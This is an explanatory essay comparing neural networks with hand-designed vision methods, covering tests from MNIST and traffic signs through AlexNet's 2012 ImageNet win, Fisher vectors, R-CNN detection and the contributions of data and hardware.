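In 1995, LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories compared its convolutional networks with other methods, using 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. This collection later became known as MNIST. The group's fuller 1998 paper used the same digits, as did many other groups afterwards, so one can compare methods across seventeen years by the number of mistakes they made on the same test.

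| Year | Best network | Mistakes | Best alternative | Mistakes | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Three convolutional networks combined | 70 | Support vector machine | 110 | 36% fewer |
| 1998 | The same | 70 | Support vector machine with shifted digits | 80 | 13% fewer |
| 2002 | The same | 70 | Improved version of the above | 56 | 25% more |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with warped digits | 40 | The same | 56 | 29% fewer |
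| 2012 | 35 convolutional networks combined | 23 | Nearest neighbour with flexible matching | 52 | 56% fewer |

LeCun and colleagues called the accuracy of the 1995 support vector machine remarkable because, unlike the convolutional network, it had no built-in knowledge of images. It would have been just as accurate if the pixels of every digit had been scrambled in the same way. Scrambling would have made a convolutional network less accurate, because its filters depend on which pixels are neighbours.

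Researchers soon gave the support vector machine some of that knowledge. Its boundary depends only on the *support vectors*, the training examples closest to it, so they trained the machine once, kept the support vectors, added copies shifted slightly in different directions, and trained it again. The new boundary accounts for the fact that a 7 shifted by a pixel is still a 7. Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf refined this method in 2002. They straightened slanting digits, allowed shifts of two pixels and reduced the error rate to 0.56%, against 0.7% for the best network published in 1998.

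The support vector machine's lead was 14 digits out of 10,000. If the two programs' mistakes were independent, chance alone would fairly often produce a difference of about 11 in either direction, so this lead is weak evidence that the support vector machine was better. The networks' 10-digit lead in 1998 is no stronger as evidence.

The networks regained the lead in 2003, when Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft trained one on digits warped as if drawn on a rubber sheet. Nine years later, Schmidhuber's group combined 35 larger networks, trained on graphics chips, and made 23 mistakes. The best alternative by then, a nearest-neighbour program that allowed one digit to bend before comparing it with another, made 52. That was more than twice as many, but most practical users would not have noticed a difference of 29 digits.

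Both sides kept the original 60,000 handwritten training digits and added only altered copies of them, so the networks' later gains on this test came from better training, more artificial examples and more computing.

### Toys, small photograph collections and traffic signs

Digits are flat, centred and all roughly the same size. LeCun, Fu Jie Huang and Léon Bottou wanted a test in which the same object could look very different, so in 2004 they photographed 50 toys under six lightings and from many angles. Their collection, NORB, has five categories: animals, people, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. The programs trained on five toys from each category and then had to classify the other five.

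On images of toys against plain backgrounds, the support vector machine had an error rate of around 13% and the convolutional network about 7%, close to half as many mistakes. In a harder version of the test, the toys were off-centre with clutter around them. Huang and LeCun reported in 2006 that a support vector machine had an error rate of 43.3% on this version and the network 7.2%, a reduction of 83%.

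The network's large lead here is over a support vector machine that received raw pixels (or a compressed form of them). The comparison therefore shows how much a network improves on a classifier that has no features. It did not include the best alternative, a support vector machine on good hand-designed features.

Huang and LeCun also trained a support vector machine on the features that the network had learned. Its error rate was 5.9%, lower than the network's own. The network's advantage therefore came entirely from its features, not from a better classifier.

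Convolutional networks did worse than good hand-designed features when the two were compared on the small Caltech-101 collection. In 2009, with about 30 training pictures per category, LeCun's group reached about 65% accuracy with convolutional networks, roughly what Lazebnik and colleagues had achieved with visual words in 2006. In the same year as LeCun's result, Jianchao Yang and colleagues reported about 73% with a support vector machine on SIFT features. The network made about 30% more mistakes than Yang's system. Three thousand photographs were apparently too few for the network to learn features as good as those engineers had already designed.

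The German traffic sign contest of 2011 supplied many more examples, with 39,209 training pictures of 43 kinds of sign. It also had entries that used proper hand-designed features. The pictures came from a moving car, so some signs were blurred, dim or partly hidden. These are the results on the 12,630 test pictures:

| Entry | Error rate | Signs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 convolutional networks combined | 0.54% | 68 |
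| People, on average | 1.16% | 147 |
| One convolutional network | 1.69% | 213 |
| Random forest on hand-designed features | 3.86% | 488 |

A *random forest* combines the votes of many decision trees. The one tested here used features that recorded the directions of edges in small squares of the picture, much as SIFT does. The single network, from Pierre Sermanet and LeCun, made 56% fewer mistakes than the forest, and the combination of networks from Schmidhuber's group made 86% fewer. These gaps amount to hundreds of signs, so they are very unlikely to be due to luck.

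The random forest may have been a weak baseline, however. In 2013 Markus Mathias and colleagues reduced the error to about 1.5% without a neural network, by combining several kinds of hand-designed features with a more elaborate classifier. Their method beat the single network of 2011 and closed more than two thirds of the gap, counted in misclassified signs, between the random forest and the combined networks. The combined networks still made over 60% fewer mistakes than this method.

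### Finding faces

To find faces in a photograph, a program has to check a vast number of small windows, nearly all of which contain no face. Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade at Carnegie Mellon University used small neural networks for this in the 1990s. A network classifies a square of 20 by 20 pixels as face or non-face, and the program slides the square over the picture at many sizes. During training, the program ran on pictures without faces and added its false alarms to the training set as examples of what to reject.

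Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a faster method in 2001. Their features are very crude. Each one adds up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracts the brightness in a neighbouring one, since the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks. To do this quickly, the program first computes a table in which $I(x,y)$ is the total brightness of everything above and to the left of the point $(x,y)$. The sum for any rectangle is then

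$$I(x_2,y_2)-I(x_1,y_2)-I(x_2,y_1)+I(x_1,y_1),$$

which takes four look-ups, however large the rectangle is. A learning program selects a few thousand useful features from a far larger number of candidates and arranges them in stages. The first stage uses just two features and throws out roughly half of the windows that contain no face. Only the few windows that pass every stage get the full examination.

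Viola and Jones compared the two detectors on 130 photographs containing 507 faces. Which one was more accurate depended on how many false alarms one would tolerate over the whole set:

| False alarms | Rowley and colleagues, faces found | Viola and Jones, faces found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| 31 | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| 95 | 89.2% | 92.9% |

The network missed 30% fewer faces than the newer detector at the strictest setting but about 50% more at the loosest, so it is hard to say which was more accurate. The newer detector ran about 15 times faster and could process live video on an ordinary computer of the day.

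Henry Schneiderman and Kanade, also at Carnegie Mellon, probably had the most accurate detector at the time. It was a statistical one that found 94.4% of faces with 65 false alarms on nearly the same photographs, although it was far slower than the other two. The neural network dated from a few years before its rivals, so it had been among the best when it came out. But between 2000 and 2012, anyone who wanted to find faces had good reasons to choose another method, and camera makers generally did.

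### Following a road

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau began at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, steered a van with a very small neural network. The network took in a picture of 30 by 32 pixels and chose one of about 30 steering directions. A later version was trained on a few minutes of a person's driving. Because a careful driver never demonstrates how to recover from a mistake, Pomerleau also shifted the pictures sideways, as though the van had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring it back.

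Researchers at the same university had designed programs by hand to drive the same kind of van. One classified pixels as road or not by their colour and fitted the outline of a road to the result. Another tracked painted lines with an explicit model of the lane. In 1989 Pomerleau reported that after about half an hour of training, ALVINN drove a test path through the campus about as well as the best of these programs, which had taken months to develop and tune. So at first the neural network saved labour but drove little or no better. ALVINN later drove for 90 miles on public highways at up to about 70 miles an hour.

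Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich took the opposite approach and gave their program equations for how roads curve and how a car moves. The program used these to predict where the edges of the lane would appear in the next picture, searched only there, and used the difference between the predicted and observed positions to correct its estimates. In 1995 one of their cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back, about 1,700 kilometres. It drove itself for about 95% of the distance, controlling both steering and speed, and reached 175 kilometres an hour.

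ALVINN and the engineered car never drove the same road under the same rules, so they have no comparable error rates. The engineered car went faster and further, but it also had better hardware and drove on a German motorway, which is a very regular kind of road.

For a drive across the United States in 1995, Pomerleau replaced ALVINN with RALPH, a program that has no neural network, evidently because he had concluded that simple geometry worked better. RALPH transforms the picture into a view from above and tries several possible road curvatures, keeping the one that best straightens the lane markings, tyre tracks and other features running along the road. It steered for 98% of the 2,849 miles while people worked the pedals.

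### Whether variety and data explain the lead

The number of training images alone can't explain why the networks' lead varied between tests. MNIST had more training images than the traffic sign contest, with nearly 6,000 for each digit, yet for years the networks' lead on it was tiny or negative. Much of the difference between one handwritten 7 and another is a small shift or slant, and DeCoste and Schölkopf could build knowledge of these variations into a support vector machine by hand.

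Variation in the images seems to matter more, and the best evidence comes from the toy images in NORB. Its plain and cluttered versions show the same objects, but the cluttered version has twelve times as many training images (291,600 against 24,300). The support vector machine's error rate was still more than three times as high on the cluttered version, while the network's barely changed. Variation that nobody has removed by hand hurts a method that works from raw pixels, but a network can learn to ignore it.

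A network needs enough examples to learn what to measure in an image. Networks did worse than hand-designed features on Caltech-101, with 30 photographs per category, and much better on the traffic signs, with an average of about 900. This fits the prediction that their lead should shrink when examples are scarce. In the tests against ID3, however, Shavlik and colleagues found that backpropagation did relatively better with small training sets on soybeans and pronunciation. The input in those tests was already a list of meaningful facts or letters, so the networks did not have to learn from pixels what to measure, which is probably the part that takes so many examples.

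Faces and roads fit this pattern less well. Both vary a great deal with lighting and background and had plenty of possible training material, but other methods matched or beat the networks. One reason may be that engineers happened to know something that stays constant in each case, namely that eyes are darker than cheeks and that lane markings run along the road. The other is that the networks were tiny, limited by the computers of the 1990s and by the need to run quickly.

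The dates of these tests make the pattern harder to interpret. Neural networks' large leads, on toys and traffic signs, came from 2004 onwards. Most of the tests where they led narrowly or not at all were earlier, when networks were smaller and people knew less about training them. Caltech-101 is an exception, since a modern convolutional network lost there in 2009. Before 2012, nobody had published a test of a large convolutional network against the best hand-designed features on a very large collection of everyday photographs.

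## ImageNet 2012 and object detection

In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, every team had the same training photographs, and the organisers withheld the answers for another 100,000 test photographs. AlexNet made 37% fewer mistakes than the runner-up, a system built on Fisher vectors. This is one of the larger gains the evidence supports. On the 2010 photographs, with one guess per photograph, AlexNet made 18% fewer mistakes than its best rival. When the programs also had to locate the object, most of AlexNet's lead came from animals and other natural things.

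### How a Fisher vector describes a photograph

The runner-up came from the University of Tokyo, but the Xerox team that won in 2011 published a fuller account of its own Fisher vector system. Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, give these steps:

1. The program shrinks the photograph to about 100,000 pixels and computes SIFT descriptors for about 1,000 patches, at several sizes and all over the picture.
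2. It compresses each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64, with the same mathematics that eigenfaces use on whole faces.
3. It compares the patches with a Gaussian mixture, the weighted sum of bell curves familiar from speech recognition. The program has fitted this mixture in advance to patches from many photographs, so each bell curve stands for a common kind of patch, much like a visual word.
4. For each bell curve, it records how this photograph's patches differ from the typical ones. These records, joined end to end, are the Fisher vector.
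5. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the vector, and the five categories with the highest scores are the program's guesses.

The fourth step is what separates this method from a bag of visual words. Suppose the photograph has patch descriptors $x_1,\ldots,x_T$, and bell curve $i$ has weight $w_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. Let $\gamma_t(i)$ be the probability that patch $t$ belongs to curve $i$. The program computes two lists of numbers for each curve:

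$$a_i=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(i)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(i)\left[\frac{(x_t-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}-1\right].$$

The list $a_i$ gives the direction of the patches from the centre of the curve, and $b_i$ shows whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Each list has 64 numbers, one for each number in a descriptor. There are 256 bell curves, so the Fisher vector has $2 \times 64 \times 256 = 32{,}768$ numbers.

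The extra length captures differences between photographs that a bag of visual words misses, as an invented example with one number per patch shows. Take a bell curve with centre 10 and spread 2. One photograph has two patches near this curve, both with the value 12, and another has two with the values 6 and 14. A bag of visual words gives both photographs the same count of two. Without the constants, the average deviation $a$ is 1 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, while $b$ is 0 for the first and 3 for the second.

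In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues also record how often each bell curve occurs, which adds 256 numbers for a total of 33,024. They show that a bag of visual words amounts to keeping only those 256. They also explain that ordinary background does little harm because the mixture already fits typical patches, so their deviations roughly cancel out and the vector mostly describes what is unusual about the picture. Background still makes the vector shorter when the object is small, so the program rescales every vector to the same length.

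Longer vectors improved accuracy considerably on a collection of this size. Sánchez and Perronnin's simplest version put the right label among its five guesses for 32.7% of the 2010 photographs with 16 bell curves, and for 46.2% with 256. With ten categories instead of 1,000, the same change raised accuracy only from 97.5% to 98.2%. They went on to use vectors of up to 524,000 numbers, or two megabytes per photograph, which would have filled about 2.8 terabytes for the 2010 collection. Much of their work went into compressing these vectors by a factor of 64 or more with little loss of accuracy. AlexNet therefore beat a recent method designed for very large collections.

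### How AlexNet works

AlexNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through eight layers with learned weights. The layer sizes below come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The weight counts are calculated from those sizes and leave out the one bias per filter or unit.

| Layer | Contents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
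| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 pixels, 3 colours | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5, on 48 inputs | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3, on 256 inputs | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3, on 192 inputs | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3, on 192 inputs | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 units, each connected to 9,216 inputs | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units, each connected to 4,096 inputs | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 units, one per category | 4.1 million |

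AlexNet has about 61 million weights, which its builders report as 60 million. The first five layers are convolutional. They detect most of the visual features but contain only 4% of the weights, because each filter uses the same weights at every position. After the first, second and fifth layers, the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift in an object's position has little effect. The last three layers combine information from the whole picture, and the final one turns its 1,000 scores into probabilities.

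A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise 1.2 million labelled training photographs. To guard against this, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained theirs on random 224-pixel squares cut from 256-pixel pictures, and on mirror images of these squares, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each photograph. They also varied the colours slightly, as a change of lighting would.

The other safeguard against overfitting, *dropout*, was new. For every training example, the program set the output of each unit in the sixth and seventh layers to zero with a probability of one half. Because a unit couldn't depend on any particular other unit being active, it had to learn a feature that was useful in combination with many others. During testing, all the units were active, and the program halved the outputs of those two layers to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps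 needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

Rectified linear units kept the training time manageable. In a smaller four-layer network, they reached a given training error six times faster than the usual S-shaped units. AlexNet still took five to six days to train on two graphics cards, going through the training set about 90 times. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the builders put half of the filters on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. A smaller network that fitted on one card, with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher.

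AlexNet's builders also measured the effects of other design choices. Removing one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two points. Scaling each unit's response by the responses of its neighbours lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap lowered it by 0.3. Each of these effects was much smaller than the ten-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up.

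### The scores

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list every team's results for the first five years. These are the top-5 errors of the two best teams each year, counting only entries that kept to the supplied training photographs:

| Year | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% | Xerox, Fisher vectors | 33.6% |
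| 2011 | Xerox, Fisher vectors | 25.8% | Amsterdam, hand-designed features | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Toronto, AlexNet | 16.4% | Tokyo, Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% | Singapore, convolutional networks | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google, convolutional network | 6.7% | Oxford, convolutional networks | 7.3% |

The ImageNet contest had clear winners before AlexNet. In 2010 and 2011, the winner made about 16% fewer mistakes than the runner-up and led by just over five percentage points. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was nearly twice as large in points and more than twice as large in relative terms. The French researcher correctly recalled that three rivals finished within a point of one another. Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%.

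The best of the older methods did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011, but the organisers had changed some of the categories. The error rate of Xerox, the 2011 winner, rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, which suggests that the new categories were a little harder. The worse result therefore doesn't show that the older methods had stopped improving.

The famous figure of 15.3% isn't in the table because it came partly from networks trained on extra data. The Toronto team trained two networks on the whole ImageNet collection of autumn 2011, about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, then adjusted them to the contest's 1,000 categories. Averaging these two with five networks trained only on the contest data gave 15.3%. The five alone scored 16.4%, and a single one scored 18.2%. Since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, 16.4% is the fairer comparison with its 26.2%.

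Krizhevsky and his co-authors ran most of their experiments on the 2010 photographs, because those were the only ones with published answers. There they could compare a single network with Sánchez and Perronnin's system, an average of two classifiers that had set the best published result on that test. They also tried a much larger set of 10,184 categories, with an extra layer in the network. Depending on the test and the number of guesses, the reduction in errors varies threefold:

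| Test | Guesses allowed | Best alternative | AlexNet | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 contest, extra training data | 5 | 26.2% | 15.3% | 42% |
| 2012 contest, same training data | 5 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |
| 2010 photographs | 5 | 25.7% | 17.0% | 34% |
| 2010 photographs | 1 | 45.7% | 37.5% | 18% |
| 10,184 categories | 5 | 60.9% | 40.9% | 33% |
| 10,184 categories | 1 | 78.1% | 67.4% | 14% |

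On the 2010 photographs, the network's error rate was 8.2 percentage points lower than the Fisher vectors' with one guess and 8.7 points lower with five. The relative reduction nearly doubles with five guesses, mainly because the starting error is lower. When the network's first guess was wrong, one of its next four was right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the Fisher vectors. In one published example, every plausible label the network offered for a photograph of a leopard was some kind of cat.

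The right row to quote depends on the use. Software that sorts holiday photographs gives each one a single label, so 18% is the relevant figure. A search engine can store several labels for each picture, so it gains more from the network. The five-guess figures are probably fairer for judging how well each method recognises what is in a crowded picture.

For the 2010 comparison, the abstract on the conference's page for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives errors of 18.9% with five guesses and 39.7% with one, instead of 17.0% and 37.5%. It also lists 500,000 units where the reprint has 650,000, so it probably describes an earlier version of the network. With those error rates, the reductions would be 26% and 13%.

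### Whether luck could explain the lead

In their 2014 paper, Russakovsky and colleagues checked how much each error rate depended on the particular photographs in the test set. At least 20,000 times, they drew a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error. After they dropped the most extreme 0.1% of results, the error ranged from 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and from 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The choice of photographs can't explain the nine-point gap between these ranges.

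The calculation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as a fortunate training run or an unusually skilled team. The best evidence against such luck is that other people could rebuild the network. A group at Berkeley made a simplified copy whose top-1 error on the 2012 photographs was 2.2 points higher than the original's, a small difference compared with the original's lead.

### Finding the object as well as naming it

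The 2012 contest had a second task, *localisation*, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. A guess counted only if the label was right and the box overlapped the object enough to meet the PASCAL VOC standard. AlexNet had an error of 34.2%, against 50.0% for the runner-up, from Oxford, so it made 32% fewer mistakes. The Toronto team had added only a simple step that predicts the corners of the box from the network's output, whereas Oxford used the part-based detector that had led the field for years.

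Oxford's system may not have been the best alternative to AlexNet. A team from Amsterdam won the localisation task in 2011 with an error of 42.5%, using hand-designed features, but did not enter it in 2012. The categories changed between the two years, so the results are not strictly comparable. If Amsterdam had repeated its score in 2012, AlexNet's error would have been about 20% lower than Amsterdam's.

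Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, broke down the localisation results by kind of object. They ranked categories by how often a box taken from one photograph would also fit the object in another. This is rare for ping-pong balls, which are small and could be anywhere, and common for objects that fill the frame. They also measured clutter, by counting how many object-like regions a general-purpose program proposes before it hits the right one. The error rates below follow from the accuracies they report:

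| Categories | Oxford | AlexNet | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 32% |
| 427 natural | 48.6% | 23.2% | 52% |
| 573 man-made | 51.4% | 43.0% | 16% |
| 562 hardest to locate | 53.9% | 44.6% | 17% |
| 250 most cluttered | 62.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| 225 hardest to locate | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

Natural categories make up less than half of the 2012 contest's list but account for about two thirds of AlexNet's lead. The list included 120 breeds of dog, which AlexNet was very good at telling apart. If the contest had been about tools and furniture, the same two programs would have been much closer in localisation.

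On a companion page, Russakovsky and colleagues report that AlexNet beat Oxford in 825 of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet's largest lead in accuracy was 67 points, on Irish terriers. Oxford's largest leads were 69 points on bearskin hats and 65 on volleyballs. AlexNet located the volleyball in about 1% of the photographs that had one. It derived its bounding box from a description of the whole picture, while Oxford's part-based detector searched every position at many sizes, which suits small objects. The two systems' mistakes differed enough that always choosing the better of their two answers would have got another 8.3% of the photographs right.

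AlexNet's lead was much more even when the task was only to label images, without drawing boxes. It beat Tokyo's Fisher vectors on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its largest leads were 52 points on weasels and 39 on Great Danes, but it also led by 36 on spatulas. Its largest losses, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, were only six points. So its weakness on small and man-made objects seems to come largely from how it placed its boxes.

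### The sceptics' test on PASCAL VOC

At the workshop after the 2012 contest, researchers argued vigorously over what the result meant. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that the main question was how far success at labelling ImageNet photographs would carry over to finding objects on PASCAL VOC. There was good reason to doubt that it would carry over well, because ImageNet photographs tend to show one object in the middle and PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled pictures to train AlexNet's 60 million weights. AlexNet's reduction in localisation errors had also shrunk to 17% on ImageNet categories that were as hard to locate as those of PASCAL VOC, and to 10% on categories that were as cluttered.

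Girshick was well placed to run the test fairly, because he had helped to develop the part-based detector that the network would have to beat. The new system, R-CNN, combines AlexNet's design with older tools:

1. An existing program, which knows nothing about particular categories, proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through the network, which gives a list of 4,096 features.
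3. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the features.
4. If two boxes for the same category overlap too much, the program keeps the one with the higher score. A final step adjusts the edges of the remaining boxes.

To make up for the shortage of pictures, the team first trained the network on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They then replaced its last layer with one for the 20 PASCAL categories plus "background" and continued training on regions from PASCAL VOC. For this second stage they used a tenth of the original step size, to avoid erasing what the network had learned.

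Detection has its own measure. A detector attaches a confidence to every box. If one accepts only the most confident boxes, nearly all are right but many objects go unfound, and accepting more boxes finds more objects at the price of more false alarms. *Average precision* is the share of accepted boxes that are right, averaged over these levels of strictness, and the final score is the mean over all categories. These are the scores on the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC:

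| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Part-based detector | 33.4% |
| Visual words, same candidate regions as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| Best other system, part-based with added context | 40.4% |
| R-CNN before adjusting the boxes | 50.2% |
| R-CNN | 53.7% |

The visual-words system is the most informative comparison because it scores the same candidate regions as R-CNN. Replacing its features and classifier with R-CNN's raised the score by 15 points before any adjustment of the boxes. With that adjustment, R-CNN beat the best other system by 13 points. Girshick and colleagues describe a similar gain on the 2012 edition as an improvement of more than 30%, measured relative to the old score. If the shortfall from a perfect score is treated as an error rate, it fell by 22% on the 2010 edition, from 59.6 to 46.3 points. That is a smaller reduction than on ImageNet, though the two percentages are only roughly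 comparable because average precision is not a simple share of right answers.

R-CNN scored highest in all 20 categories. As in the ImageNet localisation task, it gained most on animals. The score for dogs rose from 40.4% to 70.0%, while the score for bottles rose from 35.5% to 35.9%.

This time the data were not equal, because R-CNN learned its features from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while its rivals used features designed by engineers. On the 2007 edition of PASCAL, a network trained only on ImageNet, with support vector machines on top, scored 46.2%, against 33.7% for the part-based detector. Further training on PASCAL pictures raised this to 54.2%, and adjusting the boxes raised it to 58.5%. So most of what the network had learned about objects carried over from ImageNet to PASCAL, which the sceptics had doubted.

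Using a neural network did not guarantee a good result in ImageNet's own detection contest, which began in 2013 with 200 categories. The winning entry, from Amsterdam, scored 22.6%. It described candidate regions with hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to revise the scores afterwards, based on what the whole picture seemed to show. Several entries that relied more heavily on networks did worse, including one from the University of Toronto that scored 11.5%. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test pictures, helped by training on the labelled photographs from the main contest. A year after AlexNet, researchers still had to work out how to use a network for detection, and R-CNN, the first convincing solution, kept the candidate regions and support vector machines of older methods.

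### How quickly the field changed its methods

The great majority of teams in the main ImageNet contest switched to convolutional networks within a year. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

The speed of the switch is a poor measure of the gain, because a team that wants to win a contest will adopt any method that is reliably better, whether it removes a tenth of the mistakes or half of them. Switching had also become easy. The Toronto team published its code for graphics cards, and Berkeley released free software for training such networks. Adapting R-CNN's network to the ImageNet detection task took 13 hours on one card, whereas the speech researchers of the 1990s had needed special hardware to train their networks. Detection lagged behind labelling by about a year because nobody yet had a good method for it.

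The scores of teams that switched to neural networks are better evidence of the size of the gain. The test has stayed the same since 2012, so a laboratory's results before and after the switch are comparable. Amsterdam's top-5 error fell from 29.6% in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013, a 52% reduction, after it added a convolutional network. Oxford's fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 7.3% in 2014, when it used networks with up to 19 layers. Both groups were experienced and knew the older methods well, so better engineering alone is unlikely to explain AlexNet's win. But the later scores also reflect a year or two of improvements to the networks themselves.

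Between 2012 and 2014, the winning error on ImageNet fell from 16.4% to 6.7%, a reduction of 59%. Both winners were convolutional networks trained on the same photographs. The 2014 winner's error was 74% lower than that of the Fisher vectors of 2012, but this figure combines AlexNet's initial lead with two more years of work by a much larger group of researchers. As of October 2026, the best networks' first guess is correct for about nine in ten ImageNet photographs, compared with about six in ten for AlexNet.

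## How much came from data and hardware, and whether rivals could have caught up

AlexNet needed a large data set and fast chips, but these don't explain its win on their own, because the Fisher vector systems learned from the same photographs. Training on artificially varied pictures, one of AlexNet's best-known techniques, helps Fisher vectors almost as much, so the gap stays about as large as before. Later systems with hand-designed first layers did match AlexNet, but only after their builders added further layers that learn from labels, which makes these systems neural networks by most definitions.

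### From LeNet to AlexNet

LeNet-5, the digit reader in LeCun's 1998 paper, has the same general plan as AlexNet, with convolutional layers first and fully connected ones at the end. The biggest difference is size:

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per input picture | 1,024 | 150,528 | 147 times |
| Training pictures | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 times |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 times |
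| Operations to train | about 2.5 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 190,000 times |

The last row counts arithmetic operations. The AlexNet figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). The LeNet figure is a rough estimate from the formula used in that paper, which multiplies the operations for one picture by the number of pictures, the number of passes through them, and three. The three is there because the backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. LeNet-5 has about 340,000 connections with two operations each, and its builders made 20 passes through 60,000 pictures, which gives 680,000 × 60,000 × 20 × 3.

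LeNet-5 took two or three days to train and AlexNet five or six, so nearly all of the extra computation came from faster hardware and better use of it. Speech researchers found that graphics chips made training ten to a hundred times faster. If the same was true of AlexNet, training it on ordinary processors would have taken between two months and a year and a half.

Better methods also helped. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network and added later techniques such as dropout, rectified linear units and an improved way of adjusting the weights. These changes cut the network's error rate on new digits by more than half, with no extra data or computation. So hardware and data don't account for all the progress since 1989, although some of the techniques Karpathy added date from after 2012.

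### What AlexNet's builders measured

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tested several of their design choices by leaving them out one at a time. These are the resulting increases in top-1 error, taken or calculated from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*:

| Change to AlexNet | Increase in top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Remove one middle convolutional layer | about 2 points |
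| Halve the filters in most convolutional layers, to fit one graphics card | 1.7 |
| Classify one crop of each test photograph instead of averaging ten | 1.5 |
| Stop scaling each unit's response by its neighbours' | 1.4 |
| Stop varying the colours of training photographs | over 1 |
| Use pooling neighbourhoods that don't overlap | 0.4 |

On the 2010 photographs, AlexNet's accuracy with one guess was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of the Fisher vector method, so removing any single one of these features would still have left it about six points ahead.

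The six increases add up to about eight points, nearly the whole lead, but the sum means little because improvements to a network interact. Removing all of them at once can have a larger or smaller effect than the separate tests suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this in language models. Multiplying the reductions from individual improvements predicted that a modern network would need 21.7 times less computation than an older design, but together the improvements reduced it only by a factor of 7.9. The rival's score also included refinements of its own, such as averaging two classifiers, so removing refinements only from the network would make the comparison unfair.

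The AlexNet paper gives no accuracy figures for the changes that probably mattered most. It describes the network's features in their estimated order of importance, with rectified linear units first, but measures only how much these units speed up training. It says that without random crops and mirror images the network overfitted so badly that a much smaller one would have been necessary. It gives no figure for dropout either. All three changes made it practical to train a large network, so their value depended on having enough computing power to run one.

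AlexNet needed graphics chips to win, but it didn't need the largest network they allowed. The smaller network, trained on one card, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher than the full network's, and it would still have beaten the best published Fisher vector result by about 7.5 points. The comparison between the two networks slightly favours the smaller one, because the Toronto team left its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size.

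Extra data also made a modest difference. A single network that the team first trained on the whole ImageNet collection had a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one trained without the extra photographs. The first network also had an extra layer, so the extra photographs account for at most 1.6 points of the improvement. Averaging five networks without either change reduced the error slightly more.

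### The same treatment for Fisher vectors

AlexNet was trained on up to 2,048 versions of each photograph, whereas a typical Fisher vector system used only one. This might have explained part of the gap. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), an Oxford group that knew the older methods well, tested the idea in *Return of the Devil in the Details* by giving both kinds of system the same set of versions of each photograph and the same final classifier, a linear support vector machine.

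They used the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, where the task was to decide which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. From each photograph they cut five crops, one from each corner and one from the centre, and added their mirror images. All ten versions served as training examples, and for a test photograph the program added up the features of the ten versions. The scores are average precision, for which higher is better:

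| System | One version of each picture | Ten versions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 65.4% | 68.0% | 2.7 |
| Convolutional network, medium size | 77.0% | 79.9% | 2.9 |
| Network's lead | 11.6 | 11.9 | |

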